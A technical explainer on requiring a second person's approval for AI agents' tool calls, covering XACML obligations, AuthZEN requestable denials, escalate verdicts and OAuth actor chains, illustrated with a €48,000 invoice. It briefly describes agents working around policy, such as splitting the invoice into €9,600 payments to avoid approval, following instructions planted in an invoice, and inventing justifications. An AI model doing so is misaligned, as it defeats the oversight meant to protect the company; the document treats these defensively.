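# Requiring a second person's approval when an AI agent's tool call is authorized

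## What it means to require a second person for an agent's tool call

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and other software carries it out. Companies have begun to connect agents to systems where a step can move money, delete records or change running code. Many organizations already required that the person who prepares such an action not be the person who approves it, a rule older than computers. Applying this rule to an agent means holding its action, identifying the person responsible for it, and getting someone else's approval before the action takes effect.

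### Tool calls and the check on each one

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes AI agent systems as able to decide and act on their own, under limited human supervision, in pursuit of complex goals. The language model at the center of such a system produces only text, so it needs tools to affect anything outside itself. Tools are ordinary functions, such as a database query or a payment interface, that developers describe to the model. To use one, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments (for a payment, the payee, the bank account and the amount). This request is a tool call. The surrounding software executes it and returns the result to the model, which may then call another tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts reads as well as writes, so looking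 up a calendar entry is a tool call just as a bank transfer is.

Authorization is the decision whether a particular action may go ahead. It differs from authentication, which establishes who is asking. An agent with a valid login has been authenticated, but it may not be authorized to pay a particular supplier a particular amount today. Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding authorization at every call instead of once, when the agent starts work. Whoever grants a broad permission at the start cannot know which calls will follow, because the agent chooses its steps as it works, partly in response to documents it has read. In one of their examples, permission to send email places no limit on the recipient. Checking every access at the moment of use is a well-established principle, and the review does not claim it as new, but with agents the initial permission indicates very little about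 the eventual action.

Two separate components usually handle the authorization of a tool call. The policy enforcement point (PEP) intercepts the call, requests a decision, and then allows or blocks the call. The policy decision point (PDP) evaluates the organization's policy and returns the decision. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) specifies a common interface that the PDP serves and the PEP calls, so neither depends on the other's internal workings. This division lets an organization keep its policy in one place and enforce it in many. However, the PDP cannot block a call by itself, and a PEP that misinterprets the decision will enforce it incorrectly. This matters when the decision is more than a plain yes or no, such as a yes with an obligation attached or a requestable denial, which is a refusal that also indicates where to ask for approval.

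The model is neither of these components. As Surapani and colleagues put it, the model proposes, and a system outside it has to decide and enforce. A developer who writes "ask a manager before paying large invoices" into the agent's instructions has not built a control. The model may comply nearly every time, but when it doesn't, nothing stops the call from reaching the bank.

### Maker-checker

The rule about preparing and approving is most familiar from bank payments. One employee, the maker, enters a transfer. No money moves until a second employee, the checker, reviews the payee, account and amount and releases the transfer. People in banking call this maker-checker, the four-eyes principle or dual authorization. It makes fraud harder because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and it gives the bank another chance to catch honest mistakes.

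An early statement of the idea as something a computer could enforce is that of Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*. He attached to each record in a database an expression that lists the operations allowed on it and their order. As people carry out the operations, the expression turns into a history of who did what, and the system consults that history before it permits the next step. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, works this through for a company check. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the check, with the further condition that all three must be different people. After Tom has prepared the voucher and Dick has approved it, the expression reads:

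```
prepare • Tom
approve • Dick
issue   • clerk
```

Tom's role as a clerk allows him to issue checks, but the system won't let him issue this one because the first line already lists him as the preparer. He can still issue checks on vouchers that other clerks prepared. Sandhu calls this dynamic separation of duties, in which the restriction depends on what a person has done in a particular transaction. A static rule would permanently assign each employee to either preparing or issuing.

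A list of roles cannot ensure that a second person approves a voucher. Sandhu wanted supervisors to be able to stand in for clerks during lunch breaks and holidays, which is ordinary business practice. A supervisor who has prepared a voucher still holds the role that approves vouchers, and only that voucher's history shows that somebody else must approve it. Without such a history, he warned, letting supervisors act as clerks would be extremely dangerous. The mechanism works only if the names in the record are right, so Sandhu insisted that the system record user identities "with guaranteed correctness", which was demanding even when every step began with a person at a terminal.

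The official US version of this control is in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog from which organizations select safeguards. Under control AC-3(2), dual authorization, an organization lists certain privileged commands or other actions, and two authorized individuals must approve each one before it executes. NIST also calls this two-person control and presents it as protection against insiders. It advises organizations to consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and to weigh the risk of delay when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response.

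This wording is a little looser than maker-checker because it requires two approvals without specifying whether one of the two people may also have prepared the action. In a payment system the difference is small, since a maker who submits a transfer has in effect given the first approval. The word "individuals" matters more. The parent control, AC-3, concerns subjects, which the catalog describes as users or processes acting on behalf of users. An agent is a process of this kind, so access rules can apply to it, but it is much harder to count the agent as one of the two individuals. If it doesn't count, a payment that an agent submits and one person approves has at most one of the approvals that AC-3(2) requires, unless the system can also identify the person for whom the agent acted.

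### Three things that products call approval

In a hypothetical case, Alice, an accounts-payable clerk, asks an agent to pay a supplier invoice of €48,000. Company policy requires a second person for payments above €10,000. Bob is the finance manager, and Dana deployed the agent. The agent reads the invoice and produces a tool call with the supplier's name, a bank account and the amount. The PEP intercepts the call and queries the PDP, which compares the amount with the threshold, and the payment has to wait for an approval.

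The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for digital identity, illustrated its work on approvals with an agent that attempts a vendor payment above a set threshold. A manager approves the payment through the company's existing process, and the system checks it against policy again before it proceeds. The example leaves open whether the manager could also be the person who set the agent to work, but maker-checker requires them to be different people.

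Suppose first that the agent's software shows Alice the payment details and she clicks "Approve". She has confirmed her own request. If she reads the details, she can notice if the agent misread the amount or followed an instruction planted in the invoice. Her approval doesn't help if the invoice is a forgery that she believes or one that she wrote.

The software might instead ask Alice for a fingerprint or a fresh code from her phone. This is called step-up authentication, in which the same user proves her identity again, or more strongly, before a sensitive action. A PDP can request it, and Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN*, an introduction to the OpenID Foundation's authorization standard, mentions it among the extra information that may accompany a decision. A fingerprint protects against a stranger using Alice's unlocked laptop. It is weaker evidence about the invoice than the click, because Alice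 can provide it without looking at the payment.

If the software sends the request to Bob and blocks the payment until he agrees, the company has maker-checker. His approval is the only one of the three that offers any protection when Alice is dishonest or deceived. That protection is weaker than it seems if Bob approves without reading the request, but someone other than Alice could still have refused it.

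Some products distinguish confirmation from a second person's approval. At Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, members of a client organization can initiate withdrawals and changes to the list of permitted withdrawal addresses. Kraken's *Policies, approvals, and governance* states that members cannot approve their own requests and that no permission or policy setting overrides this. The system removes the initiator from the pool of possible approvers. A member with the "Execute" permission may complete an action alone where the policy allows it, and Kraken treats this as completion without approval. When a member changes an address this way, the system sends a confirmation email before the change takes effect. It sends no email if independent members have approved the change, because their approval is the safeguard. During the beta phase, the email goes to the organization's owner, who may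 not be the initiator, but Kraken plans to send it to the person who made the request.

GitHub, the code-hosting service, uses "approve" both for a check that requires a second person and for one that does not. Its Copilot agent writes code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that developers review before it enters the shared codebase. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes a maker-checker rule for repositories that require approvals. Your own approval of a Copilot pull request does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve. The same page describes a button labeled "Approve and run workflows", which starts automated jobs that may have access to passwords and other secrets. A human is supposed to inspect the changes before clicking it, but the guidance does not require a second person. Administrators can turn this step off through a setting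 introduced in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), meant for repositories whose owners prefer faster feedback and accept the risk. The statement "a human approves what Copilot does" could therefore refer to either kind of approval.

The research literature also blurs this distinction. Surapani and colleagues group just-in-time approval, consent screens and step-up authorization together as ways of keeping a human or policy authority involved in high-consequence actions. The grouping is reasonable for their purpose of contrasting these designs with agents that act freely, but an auditor who wants to know whether a second person approved a €48,000 payment would have to separate the three.

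### How the agent hides the maker

An ordinary payment system largely maintains these distinctions automatically. Alice logs in and enters the transfer, and the system stores her name as the maker. When somebody presses "Approve", the system compares that person's account with the stored name and refuses if they match.

If the agent submits the transfer under its own account, the system stores that account as the maker. Alice opens the approval queue, sees the payment she asked for, and approves it. The system compares "Alice" with the name of the agent's account, finds that they differ, and releases €48,000. Every component worked as intended and the log shows two names, but only one person was involved. This is self-approval, and the comparison fails to catch it because the account that made the call no longer belongs to the person who wanted the payment.

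The bank or accounting service that receives the call is poorly placed to notice this. It has the strongest power to refuse, but Surapani and colleagues observe that enforcement at the service can often identify only the credential holder, not the chain of people and programs behind it. A check closer to the model has access to more information about the task but is easier to bypass. If the agent used Alice's own login, the old comparison would work again, but the log would not distinguish her actions from the agent's. To avoid that choice, some systems pass along an actor chain, a record of who acts for whom.

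GitHub's rule for Copilot fixes this fault. Copilot opens the pull request, so a simple count of approvals would treat the developer who requested the work as an independent reviewer. GitHub therefore bases the exclusion on who made the request. A developer who asks Copilot for a pull request may approve it, but someone else's approval is still required. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that this is to ensure an independent review before the code is merged. The fix works because the request and the review take place on one platform that records who made the request. Alice's payment may pass through several systems from different vendors, so someone has to deliberately pass the requester's identity between them.

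Sandhu had already considered what should happen when programs take over the decisions. He wanted three separate programs to prepare, approve and issue a check, and a rule that no one programmer may modify all of them. Some of his contemporaries thought a single program could do all three steps, as long as its programmer did not also use it in production. In the invented company, Sandhu's approach addresses the risk from Dana, who could alter how the agent fills in bank details without ever requesting a payment, but not the risk from Alice. His programs applied fixed tests, such as whether a vendor had delivered the goods, while an agent's call depends on what Alice typed and on what the invoice contained. Dividing the work of building the agent is worthwhile, but the company still needs somebody other than Alice to look at this payment.

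His paper also describes a convenience that raises a problem close to the agent one. A supervisor who has prepared a voucher, and finds no other supervisor available to approve it, may ask a clerk to take over the first step in the record. The clerk's name replaces the supervisor's, the data stay the same, and the supervisor may then approve the voucher. The model for this is a paper form on which one person crosses out a signature and another signs instead, accepting responsibility for the contents. The same substitution happens whenever an agent's account submits a payment for Alice, because the account's name replaces hers on the maker's line. Unlike the agent's account, though, the clerk could have declined to sign.

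## How the policy engine can answer that approval is needed

When Alice's agent tries to pay the €48,000 invoice, the PEP requests a decision from the PDP and must act on the answer. The PDP can permit the payment on condition that the PEP first obtains an approval, refuse the payment and indicate where to request approval, or return a value that means neither yes nor no. All three forms can express the company's policy, and Bob receives the request in each case if everything works. The results differ when a PEP is incomplete, when a second policy applies to the same payment, or when Bob doesn't answer until the next day.

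### Permitting the payment with an obligation

XACML is a policy language from the standards body OASIS, which also defined the messages that a PEP and a PDP exchange. Under OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a PDP returns one of four decisions. Permit and Deny are the two effects that a rule can have. NotApplicable means that no policy matched the request. Indeterminate means that the PDP could not decide, perhaps because an attribute was missing or a policy contained an error. None of the four means that a payment must wait for approval, but a policy author can attach that requirement to a Permit as an obligation, which is an operation that the PEP must perform along with enforcing the decision.

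For Alice's payment the rule could look like this, with the condition and the data type abbreviated:

```xml
<Rule RuleId="large-payment" Effect="Permit">
  <Condition><!-- amount is above 10,000 euros --></Condition>
  <ObligationExpressions>
    <ObligationExpression FulfillOn="Permit"
        ObligationId="urn:example:second-approval">
      <AttributeAssignmentExpression
          AttributeId="urn:example:approver-role">
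        <AttributeValue DataType="&string;">finance-manager</AttributeValue>
      </AttributeAssignmentExpression>
    </ObligationExpression>
  </ObligationExpressions>
</Rule>
```

The PDP turns this expression into an obligation containing the identifier and the value "finance-manager", and returns it with the Permit. XACML standardizes the obligation's format but leaves the meaning of the identifier and its arguments to the PEP. A developer therefore has to give every PEP that might receive this obligation the code to find a finance manager and hold the payment.

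XACML also has advice, which has the same structure as an obligation but which a PEP may ignore. Advice could supply a sentence for the agent's software to show Alice. If the policy author mistakenly puts the approval requirement into advice, a PEP can comply with the standard and still pay the supplier without asking anyone. In a draft of XACML 4.0, OASIS merges obligations and advice into a single element called Notice, with an IsObligation attribute that marks whether the notice is binding.

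The FulfillOn attribute specifies which decision the obligation accompanies, and advice has an equivalent attribute, AppliesTo. If the author of Alice's rule wrote `FulfillOn="Deny"`, the rule would still permit the payment, but the PDP would never return the obligation, because this rule cannot produce a Deny. Now suppose the obligation looks up the name of Alice's manager instead of giving a role, and the directory has no entry for her. If the policy marks the name as mandatory, the rule becomes Indeterminate. If it doesn't, the PDP returns the obligation without an approver.

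When a PEP receives an obligation it has no code for, its response depends on which of three behaviors its developers chose. A base PEP or a deny-biased PEP may permit access only if it can and will carry out every obligation, so neither would pay the supplier. The deny-biased PEP also refuses access on Indeterminate and NotApplicable, while OASIS leaves the base PEP's behavior undefined in those cases. A permit-biased PEP blocks access only on a Deny whose obligations it can carry out, so it would allow Alice's €48,000 payment.

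A deny-biased PEP is the sensible choice for an agent that can move money, but it won't help if developers ignore the standard. A hurried integration that reads only the decision in the message will find a Permit and make the payment without the required approval.

### How a second policy can remove the obligation

An organization usually has several rules that apply to one request, and XACML merges their results with a combining algorithm. The algorithm also affects which obligations reach the PEP. The PDP returns an obligation only if the result at every level, from the rule containing the obligation up to the whole set of policies, matches the final decision. It doesn't return obligations from rules it did not evaluate.

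Suppose the company has another rule that lets accounts-payable clerks submit payments, with no obligation and no upper limit. Under the permit-overrides algorithm, the PDP may evaluate the rules in any order and stops at the first Permit. If it reaches the clerk rule first, it never evaluates the large-payment rule, and the PEP receives a plain Permit for €48,000. If it reaches the large-payment rule first, the PEP receives the obligation as well. OASIS warns that the set of obligations is not deterministic under this algorithm.

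The deny-unless-permit algorithm has the same weakness. This is easy to overlook because OASIS describes the algorithm as particularly useful at the top of a policy structure, where it guarantees a definite Permit or Deny. Under first-applicable, the result depends on which rule the author listed first.

Deny-overrides is safer. The PDP has to evaluate every rule before it can permit the payment, so a Permit for a large payment always includes the large-payment rule's obligation. If another rule denies the payment because the supplier is on a sanctions list, the PDP returns Deny without the approval obligation. This is correct because there is no reason to ask Bob about a payment that the company is not allowed to make. OASIS recommends a deterministic variant, such as ordered-deny-overrides, where any variation is unacceptable.

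However, an error can remove the obligation even under deny-overrides. Suppose the invoice is in dollars and the service that converts it into euros is down. The large-payment rule becomes Indeterminate, while the clerk rule still returns Permit. XACML tracks what a failed rule could have returned, and this one could only have returned Permit, so its failure doesn't block the clerk rule's Permit. The PDP returns that Permit without the obligation, because the obligation belonged to the rule that failed.

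Limiting the clerk rule to payments of €10,000 or less would fix this, because the outage would then make both rules Indeterminate and a deny-biased PEP would refuse the payment. More generally, an approval obligation is dependable only if no other rule can permit the same call. In a large collection of policies with many authors, someone has to keep checking for such rules.

### Why a long approval fits a Permit badly

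Obligations suit short tasks such as writing a log entry or sending an email. XACML requires only that the PEP "can and will" discharge the obligation, so a PEP that is certain to send the email could run the call first. An approval is useless unless it comes before the payment, and the syntax of an obligation can't express this. FulfillOn selects the decision that the obligation applies to, not when the PEP must fulfill it. The identifier's documentation therefore has to specify the timing, and the PEP's code has to implement it.

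UCON, the usage control model that Sandhu developed with Jaehong Park in the early 2000s, classifies obligations by timing. Somebody must fulfill a pre-obligation before access begins, while an ongoing obligation must hold for as long as access continues. Later work added obligations that fall due after access ends. Bob's approval is a pre-obligation. UCON also allows someone other than the person requesting access to fulfill an obligation, as maker-checker requires.

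In UCON, the system checks whether somebody has fulfilled the pre-obligation before deciding whether to grant access, whereas in XACML the PDP decides first and the PEP deals with the obligation afterwards. The order matters a good deal if Bob takes six hours to approve the call, though hardly at all if fulfillment takes a few milliseconds.

Suppose the PEP receives its Permit at 10:00 and Bob approves at 16:00. The PEP has then met its obligation and may release the payment based on the 10:00 decision, even if the company has since blocked the supplier or Alice has moved to another department. The PDP never receives Bob's answer. The Permit has no standard expiry time, and XACML has no standard identifier that a restarted PEP could use to resume the pending approval.

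The PEP could query the PDP again at 16:00. But under the rule shown above, the PDP would return the same Permit with the same obligation, and Bob would have to approve the payment again. To avoid this loop, the policy must accept an existing approval as an input.

OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Separation of Duties Version 1.0* (2024) describes a different use of obligations that doesn't require a Permit to stay open. When an employee raises a purchase order, the PDP returns a Permit with an obligation called add-history. The PEP immediately stores a record of the action, the order and the employee, as Sandhu's expressions did for a check. When somebody later asks to approve the order, the PEP includes this record in its request, and the policy denies the request if it comes from the employee who raised the order. OASIS expects the records to last for days or weeks. An end-history obligation marks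 when the PEP no longer needs them, and an optional time limit covers orders that nobody completes.

To use this method, the company would have to split Alice's payment into separate actions. The agent would create a pending payment, Bob would approve it, and a last action would release the money if the history contained his approval. One of the OASIS examples follows the same sequence, with a withdrawal request, an approval and a withdrawal. The method suits accounting software that already has pending payments. It is awkward for a tool with a single "pay" function, because Bob would have nothing to approve until the money had gone. The PEP must also record Alice, rather than the agent's account, as the employee, because a rule against approving one's own order cannot work without the user's identity. OASIS recommends including that identity in a record but does not require it.

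### Refusing the payment but offering a request

McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, attaches the need for approval to a refusal instead. The profile, AARP for short, extends the interface that Gazitt and colleagues specified, in which a decision is either true or false. For Alice's payment the PDP might return:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval_7QK2M9",
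    "reason": "approval_required",
    "access_request": {
      "template": "finance_manager_approval",
      "expires_at": "2026-10-05T10:10:00Z",
      "display": {
        "title": "Approval needed",
        "description": "A finance manager must approve this payment."
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The central rule of AARP is that a denial is still a denial when the response contains an `access_request` object, so the PEP must not let the payment through. The object only allows the PEP to submit a request for approval, either to an address in the object or to one that the PDP has published in its metadata. If the object is absent, the PEP cannot request approval, even if the reason given is "approval_required".

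The `template` value helps route the request to the right approval process. A PEP may display it or pass it on, but must not interpret it as policy. The `expires_at` value is required and sets the deadline for submitting the request, not for Bob's answer. In McGuinness's worked example, the PEP has ten minutes to submit, and the manager approves 27 minutes after the denial. A developer who confused the two deadlines would cancel valid requests.

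The PDP must also give the approval service a way to verify that a request belongs to this denial. It can use the evaluation identifier, as in Alice's response, or a signed token. If it can supply neither, it must omit `access_request` and return an ordinary denial. After Bob approves, the PEP requests a new decision from the PDP, and the payment is allowed only if that decision is "true".

Some fields are for callers without a human at a screen. The response can link to a machine-readable description of further information that the request needs, such as a business justification. McGuinness forbids an automated PEP to fabricate values that it cannot obtain. This matters for agents because a language model asked for a justification will usually produce a plausible one. A compromised PDP could use links to direct the PEP to an attacker's server, so an automated PEP must check that each address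 belongs to a trusted host before using it.

McGuinness separates missing authority from missing information. If the agent forgot to include the supplier's country, the PEP can add it and ask again without involving Bob. XACML handles this case with an Indeterminate decision that can list the missing attributes. An approval, however, does not exist yet when the PDP makes its decision, so the PEP cannot look it up and a separate process has to create it.

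### The case for a denial

McGuinness begins the argument for this form by noting that administrators used to assign most permissions in advance, so a denial while a program was running usually indicated a misconfiguration or an attack. An agent, however, regularly needs authority that nobody has yet given it. It may have no person present and no browser to open, and it can run into so many denials that building a separate integration for each approval system becomes impractical. A bare "false" also does not distinguish a forbidden payment from one that Bob could authorize in five minutes.

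The profile adds this distinction without changing what "false" means. McGuinness points out that a PDP that already supports the AuthZEN interface needs to add one object to its denials and accept one more input when the PEP sends the request again. A separate approval protocol would have duplicated the existing model and split the systems that use it. The PDP still makes the final decision because approvals often take minutes to days, and in that time the policy, the user's status or the level of risk may change.

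The strongest practical reason to return "false" is that a PEP that doesn't support AARP will block the payment. Bob never receives a request, which is inconvenient for Alice, but no money is sent without approval. If a PEP discards an XACML obligation, however, the payment goes through without approval, and the company may not find out until an audit.

The denial form can also handle errors inside the PDP better. Suppose the company writes the requirement as a rule that denies any payment above €10,000 unless the request contains a valid approval. When the currency service fails, this rule evaluates to Indeterminate. Because the rule could have returned Deny, the PDP returns Indeterminate under deny-overrides even though the clerk rule returns Permit, and a deny-biased PEP refuses the payment. The same outage silently removed the approval requirement when the policy expressed it as an obligation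 on a Permit.

A company that uses XACML can imitate AARP without adopting it by having the PDP return Deny with advice on how to request an approval. Advice is better than an obligation here because a PEP can ignore advice without harm. A permit-biased PEP that could not carry out an obligation attached to a Deny would allow the payment.

The form has two disadvantages. If the agent's software passes a bare refusal to the model, the model may look for another way to complete the task. In the OpenID Foundation's announcement, Okta vice president Nick Davis described agents that work around policy boundaries in increasingly complex ways, though he was endorsing the profile as a vendor and gave no measurements. An agent could, for example, divide Alice's invoice into five payments of €9,600 to avoid needing approval. The software should tell the model that the payment is waiting for approval,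 and the policy should still catch the smaller payments. Security teams also need to adjust alerts that treat every denial as a possible attack, or requests awaiting Bob's routine approval will set them off.

A requestable denial does not by itself require a second person. McGuinness allows a human, a risk-scoring program or another language model to resolve the request, and some requests may be approved automatically and immediately. The label "finance_manager_approval" has no effect until the approval service enforces it and excludes Alice. AARP requires that service to check the approver's eligibility, including any restriction on self-approval, before reporting success.

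The OpenID Foundation's working group approved AARP as a working draft, with Draft 1 dated June 2026, so the format may still change. Other published examples of the response use the field names `expires_in` and `request_context` where Draft 1 has `expires_at` and `binding_token`. Two products that claim to support AARP may therefore be incompatible, so a buyer should ask which version each one implements.

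### Returning a third verdict

Software built specifically for agents often adds a decision value of its own. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, part of its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, has four: allow, warn, deny and escalate. It defines eight points in an agent's operation at which software can check a policy. The one that matters for Alice comes just before a tool call runs. There the software gives the policy engine the tool's name and arguments, along with a snapshot of the agent's situation. A simplified policy in Rego, one of the languages that the specification supports, might read:

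```rego
package payment_agent

default verdict := {"decision": "deny"}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
    input.policy_target.value.amount <= 10000
}

verdict := {"decision": "escalate"} if {
    input.policy_target.value.amount > 10000
}
```

This is the easiest of the three forms to read because a payment that needs approval has its own name in the policy and the logs. An auditor can therefore count escalations separately from refusals. The snapshot also allows finer conditions. Microsoft gives the example of a Slack token that is safe for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The company could escalate a smaller payment if the agent had just read new bank details in an email.

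The host, the software that runs the agent, has to act on the verdict. The policy engine keeps no record of earlier escalations, so if Bob approves, the host has to save his approval and include it in the next snapshot. The policy also needs a rule that accepts the approval. The simplified policy above has no such rule, so it would escalate the payment every time. The engine relies on the host's snapshot, so a host that inserts a false approval will receive an "allow". Microsoft tests that its .NET and Rust implementations return identical verdicts for the same snapshot. Those tests help when moving a policy between systems, but they do not cover whom each host contacts after an escalation.

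Other designs have more than one option between allow and deny. Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), a proposed control layer for agents, has five decisions: allow, deny, modify, step-up and defer. Step-up requires a human to approve the action, while defer holds it until more context is available. For Alice's payment, an unexplained change in the supplier's bank account might justify a deferral, and the amount alone would call for step-up. AARM's step-up is different from step-up authentication, which makes the same user prove their identity again. A fingerprint prompt would therefore only confirm Alice's identity, without asking Bob to approve the payment.

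Coding agents, which edit files and run commands for a developer, commonly have "ask" rules. When a command matches one, the software pauses until the developer confirms or refuses it. This works well for preventing accidents, and the wait is short because the developer is usually at the keyboard. But the developer is also the initiator, so their confirmation is not a second person's approval. If the agent runs overnight with nobody present, an "ask" has to count as a refusal.

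A third value also creates a new way for a PEP to fail. The next two checks look almost the same:

```python
if verdict != "deny":     # runs the payment on "escalate"
    run(payment)

if verdict == "allow":    # holds the payment on "escalate"
    run(payment)
```

Both checks handled "allow" and "deny" correctly before "escalate" was added. With "escalate", the upper one allows the payment to the supplier without Bob's approval. Microsoft includes fail-closed handling for errors in processing a policy or verdict, but a host with its own carelessly written check could still make this mistake. The danger is greater if a developer puts "escalate" into a field that used to contain true or false. Python and JavaScript treat a non-empty string as true in a condition, so an older PEP would treat the escalation as permission.

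The policy engine also needs a rule for when policies disagree. If one policy returns "allow" and another returns "escalate", the engine should escalate, and a "deny" should override both. XACML's standard algorithms don't include this order because they have no value for escalation, so whoever adds the "escalate" verdict has to define the order and test it.

### Choosing among the three

The table compares the forms on the four points that cause most of the trouble.

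| | Permit with an obligation | Requestable denial | Approval-required verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PEP ignores the extra field or value | The payment goes through | The PEP blocks the payment, and nobody receives a request | Depends on whether the PEP tests for "allow" or for "deny" |
| Two policies disagree | A Deny can remove the obligation, which is harmless; another Permit can also remove it, which is not | The PDP should offer a request only if an approval could change the result | The engine needs an explicit order, with deny first, then escalate, then allow |
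| The approval takes a day | The PEP has to hold an old Permit, unless the application has separate steps for creating and approving | The PEP keeps a reference to the request and asks for a new decision later | Depends on whether the host can save its state and resume |
| The PDP learns who approved | No, unless the PEP includes the approval in a later request | It receives a reference to the approval, which may not include the approver's name | Only if the host includes the name in a later snapshot |

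The bottom row shows a limitation of all three forms. Even in AARP, the approval that the PEP presents to the PDP in McGuinness's examples consists of an identifier and some times, plus a signed value in one case, with no readable field for the approver. A PDP that can look up the identifier may be able to identify Bob as the approver. Otherwise, it can establish only that an approval exists, and it has to rely on another service to have excluded Alice.

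An obligation on a Permit is reasonable for a company that already uses XACML, controls the code of all its PEPs, and only needs approvals that come quickly. If approvals take longer, the same company would do better with the history method, as long as its applications can hold a pending transaction. An approval-required verdict suits a single agent platform whose developers maintain both the policy engine and the host. It is also the natural choice for coding agents.

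A requestable denial fits Alice's payment best because Bob may take hours to respond, the agent and the payment system may come from different vendors, and an outdated PEP should refuse the payment. The company can get the main benefit before the standard is final by returning "false" with its own instructions for requesting approval, since the AuthZEN interface leaves the contents of the context object to the implementer. This private format would need some conversion if the company later adopts AARP.

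A system can also combine these forms. An agent platform might use "escalate" internally to pause the agent and tell Alice what is happening, while the PEP in front of the payment service receives only true or false. The software that translates between them should turn every value other than an explicit "allow" into a denial. It must also treat a Permit with an obligation as a denial until Bob has approved and the PDP has made a new decision.

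## Finding out who initiated the call

A company that wants to stop Alice from approving her own payment might start with a short rule in its approval service:

```python
if approver.id != token.sub:
    accept(approval)
```

Here `sub` is the subject of the access token, the credential that the agent presents with its call. If the subject is Alice, the rule rejects her approval and accepts Bob's. If the subject is the agent, the rule accepts anyone's approval, including Alice's, because no human approver matches the subject. A test in which Bob approves will succeed in both cases, so the company may not notice that the rule does nothing in the second.

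The approval service needs the names of everyone whose instruction or input led to the call. The token may contain some of those names, depending on how the agent obtained it.

### What the token says about Alice

Agents commonly get their tokens through OAuth, a framework in which an authorization server issues credentials for limited access to other systems. Under OAuth's client credentials method, the agent logs in as itself and no user takes part. The resulting token might contain:

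```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "payments-agent",
  "client_id": "payments-agent",
  "scope": "payments:create"
}
```

Each named field is called a claim. The `iss` claim identifies the server that issued the token, and `client_id` identifies the registered software. This method is convenient for unattended agents, but nothing in the token identifies Alice, so a PDP that receives only these claims cannot determine that she asked for the payment.

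OAuth Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 8693 in 2020, can keep her name. The agent sends the authorization server a token that represents Alice, together with a credential of its own, and receives a new token that names both:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "sub_profile": "user",
  "client_id": "payments-agent",
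  "act": {
    "iss": "https://login.example.com",
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
  }
}
```

The subject is now Alice, and the `act` claim identifies the agent as the party acting for her. With this token, the short rule would reject her approval.

RFC 8693 requires only a `sub` inside `act`. The other two fields follow McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), a draft proposal for using `act` consistently. The profile requires an `iss` for each actor, because an identifier such as "payments-agent" is unique only within the system that assigned it. It also recommends `sub_profile`, which classifies a party as a user, a service or an AI agent. That claim comes from another draft, the IETF's *OAuth Entity Profiles* (2026). An approval service can use it to detect that a token's subject is not a person. The `client_id` is a poor substitute for either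 claim, since one registration may cover many agents.

If Alice asks a general finance assistant, which hands the payment to a specialized agent, the `act` claims are nested. Without the extra fields, the token would look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "finance-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the agent making the call, and the innermost identifies the agent Alice first authorized. McGuinness recommends supporting at least four levels when chains cross organizations. A server that receives a longer chain than it supports must reject the token, and an authorization server must not shorten a chain to make it fit.

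An actor can also be a person. Suppose Carol, who heads accounts payable, is on leave and has delegated her authority to Alice. When Alice uses the agent, the token may have Carol as its subject and Alice inside one of the `act` claims. A rule that only stops the subject from approving would then let Alice approve the payment she initiated. The approval service therefore has to read the whole actor chain and collect every person in it.

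Even a complete chain may not identify the person who made the request. McGuinness defines the subject as the party whose authorization the actor is exercising. Suppose Alice once connected her payment account to an agent that her whole team uses. If Bob asks that agent to pay an invoice, the token's subject is still "alice@example.com", so a check that compares the approver with the subject would let Bob approve his own request. The same stored access could also be used to get a token in Alice's name when she hasn't requested anything.

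### The approval profile's rules on delegation

The AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile, which defines requestable denials, puts the person or organization for whom the agent acts in the AuthZEN subject. The immediate actor goes in the `client.actor` field, which can also contain the earlier actors. If the PEP recorded the actor elsewhere in its first query to the PDP, it may move that information when it submits the approval request, but must not drop it.

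The service that receives the request must authenticate the PEP and verify that the PEP's credential authorizes the whole claimed chain. If the service checked only the last link, a PEP could present a genuine credential for the payments agent and falsely claim that the agent was working for Erin, another clerk. The service would then exclude Erin and let Alice approve. The profile requires the service to reject a request whose chain it cannot verify, though it may keep the unverified claim for auditing. The `client.source` field can identify the chat session that produced the request, but the service may not base an authorization decision on it unless it has independently verified the contents.

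Verifying the chain is still necessary even though the request is bound to its denial. By comparing the two, the service would detect if a PEP had changed the subject from Alice to Erin. However, McGuinness excludes the actor recorded in the subject's properties from the comparison because the PEP is allowed to move it, so only verifying the chain would reveal that a PEP had named the wrong agent.

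The profile lets each organization choose the approver, and the organization may route a request using any identity in the chain. In McGuinness's example of an agent working for a user, the agent's owner approves the request. The owner is a second person only if someone else is the user, so an employee who set up her own agent would be asked to approve her own request.

These rules depend on the PEP having a person to put in the subject field. If the agent obtained its token with client credentials, the PEP has to get the person's identity from another source.

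### The state of the OAuth drafts

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026) points out that RFC 8693, though a finished standard, lacks interoperable rules for preserving and validating a chain over several exchanges. Two vendors can both support `act` and still lose the record of Alice's assistant, or of Alice herself, between their systems. The paper proposes six profiles to fix this. Four disclose less than the full chain, so a company that has to find every human in it needs one of the two full-disclosure profiles.

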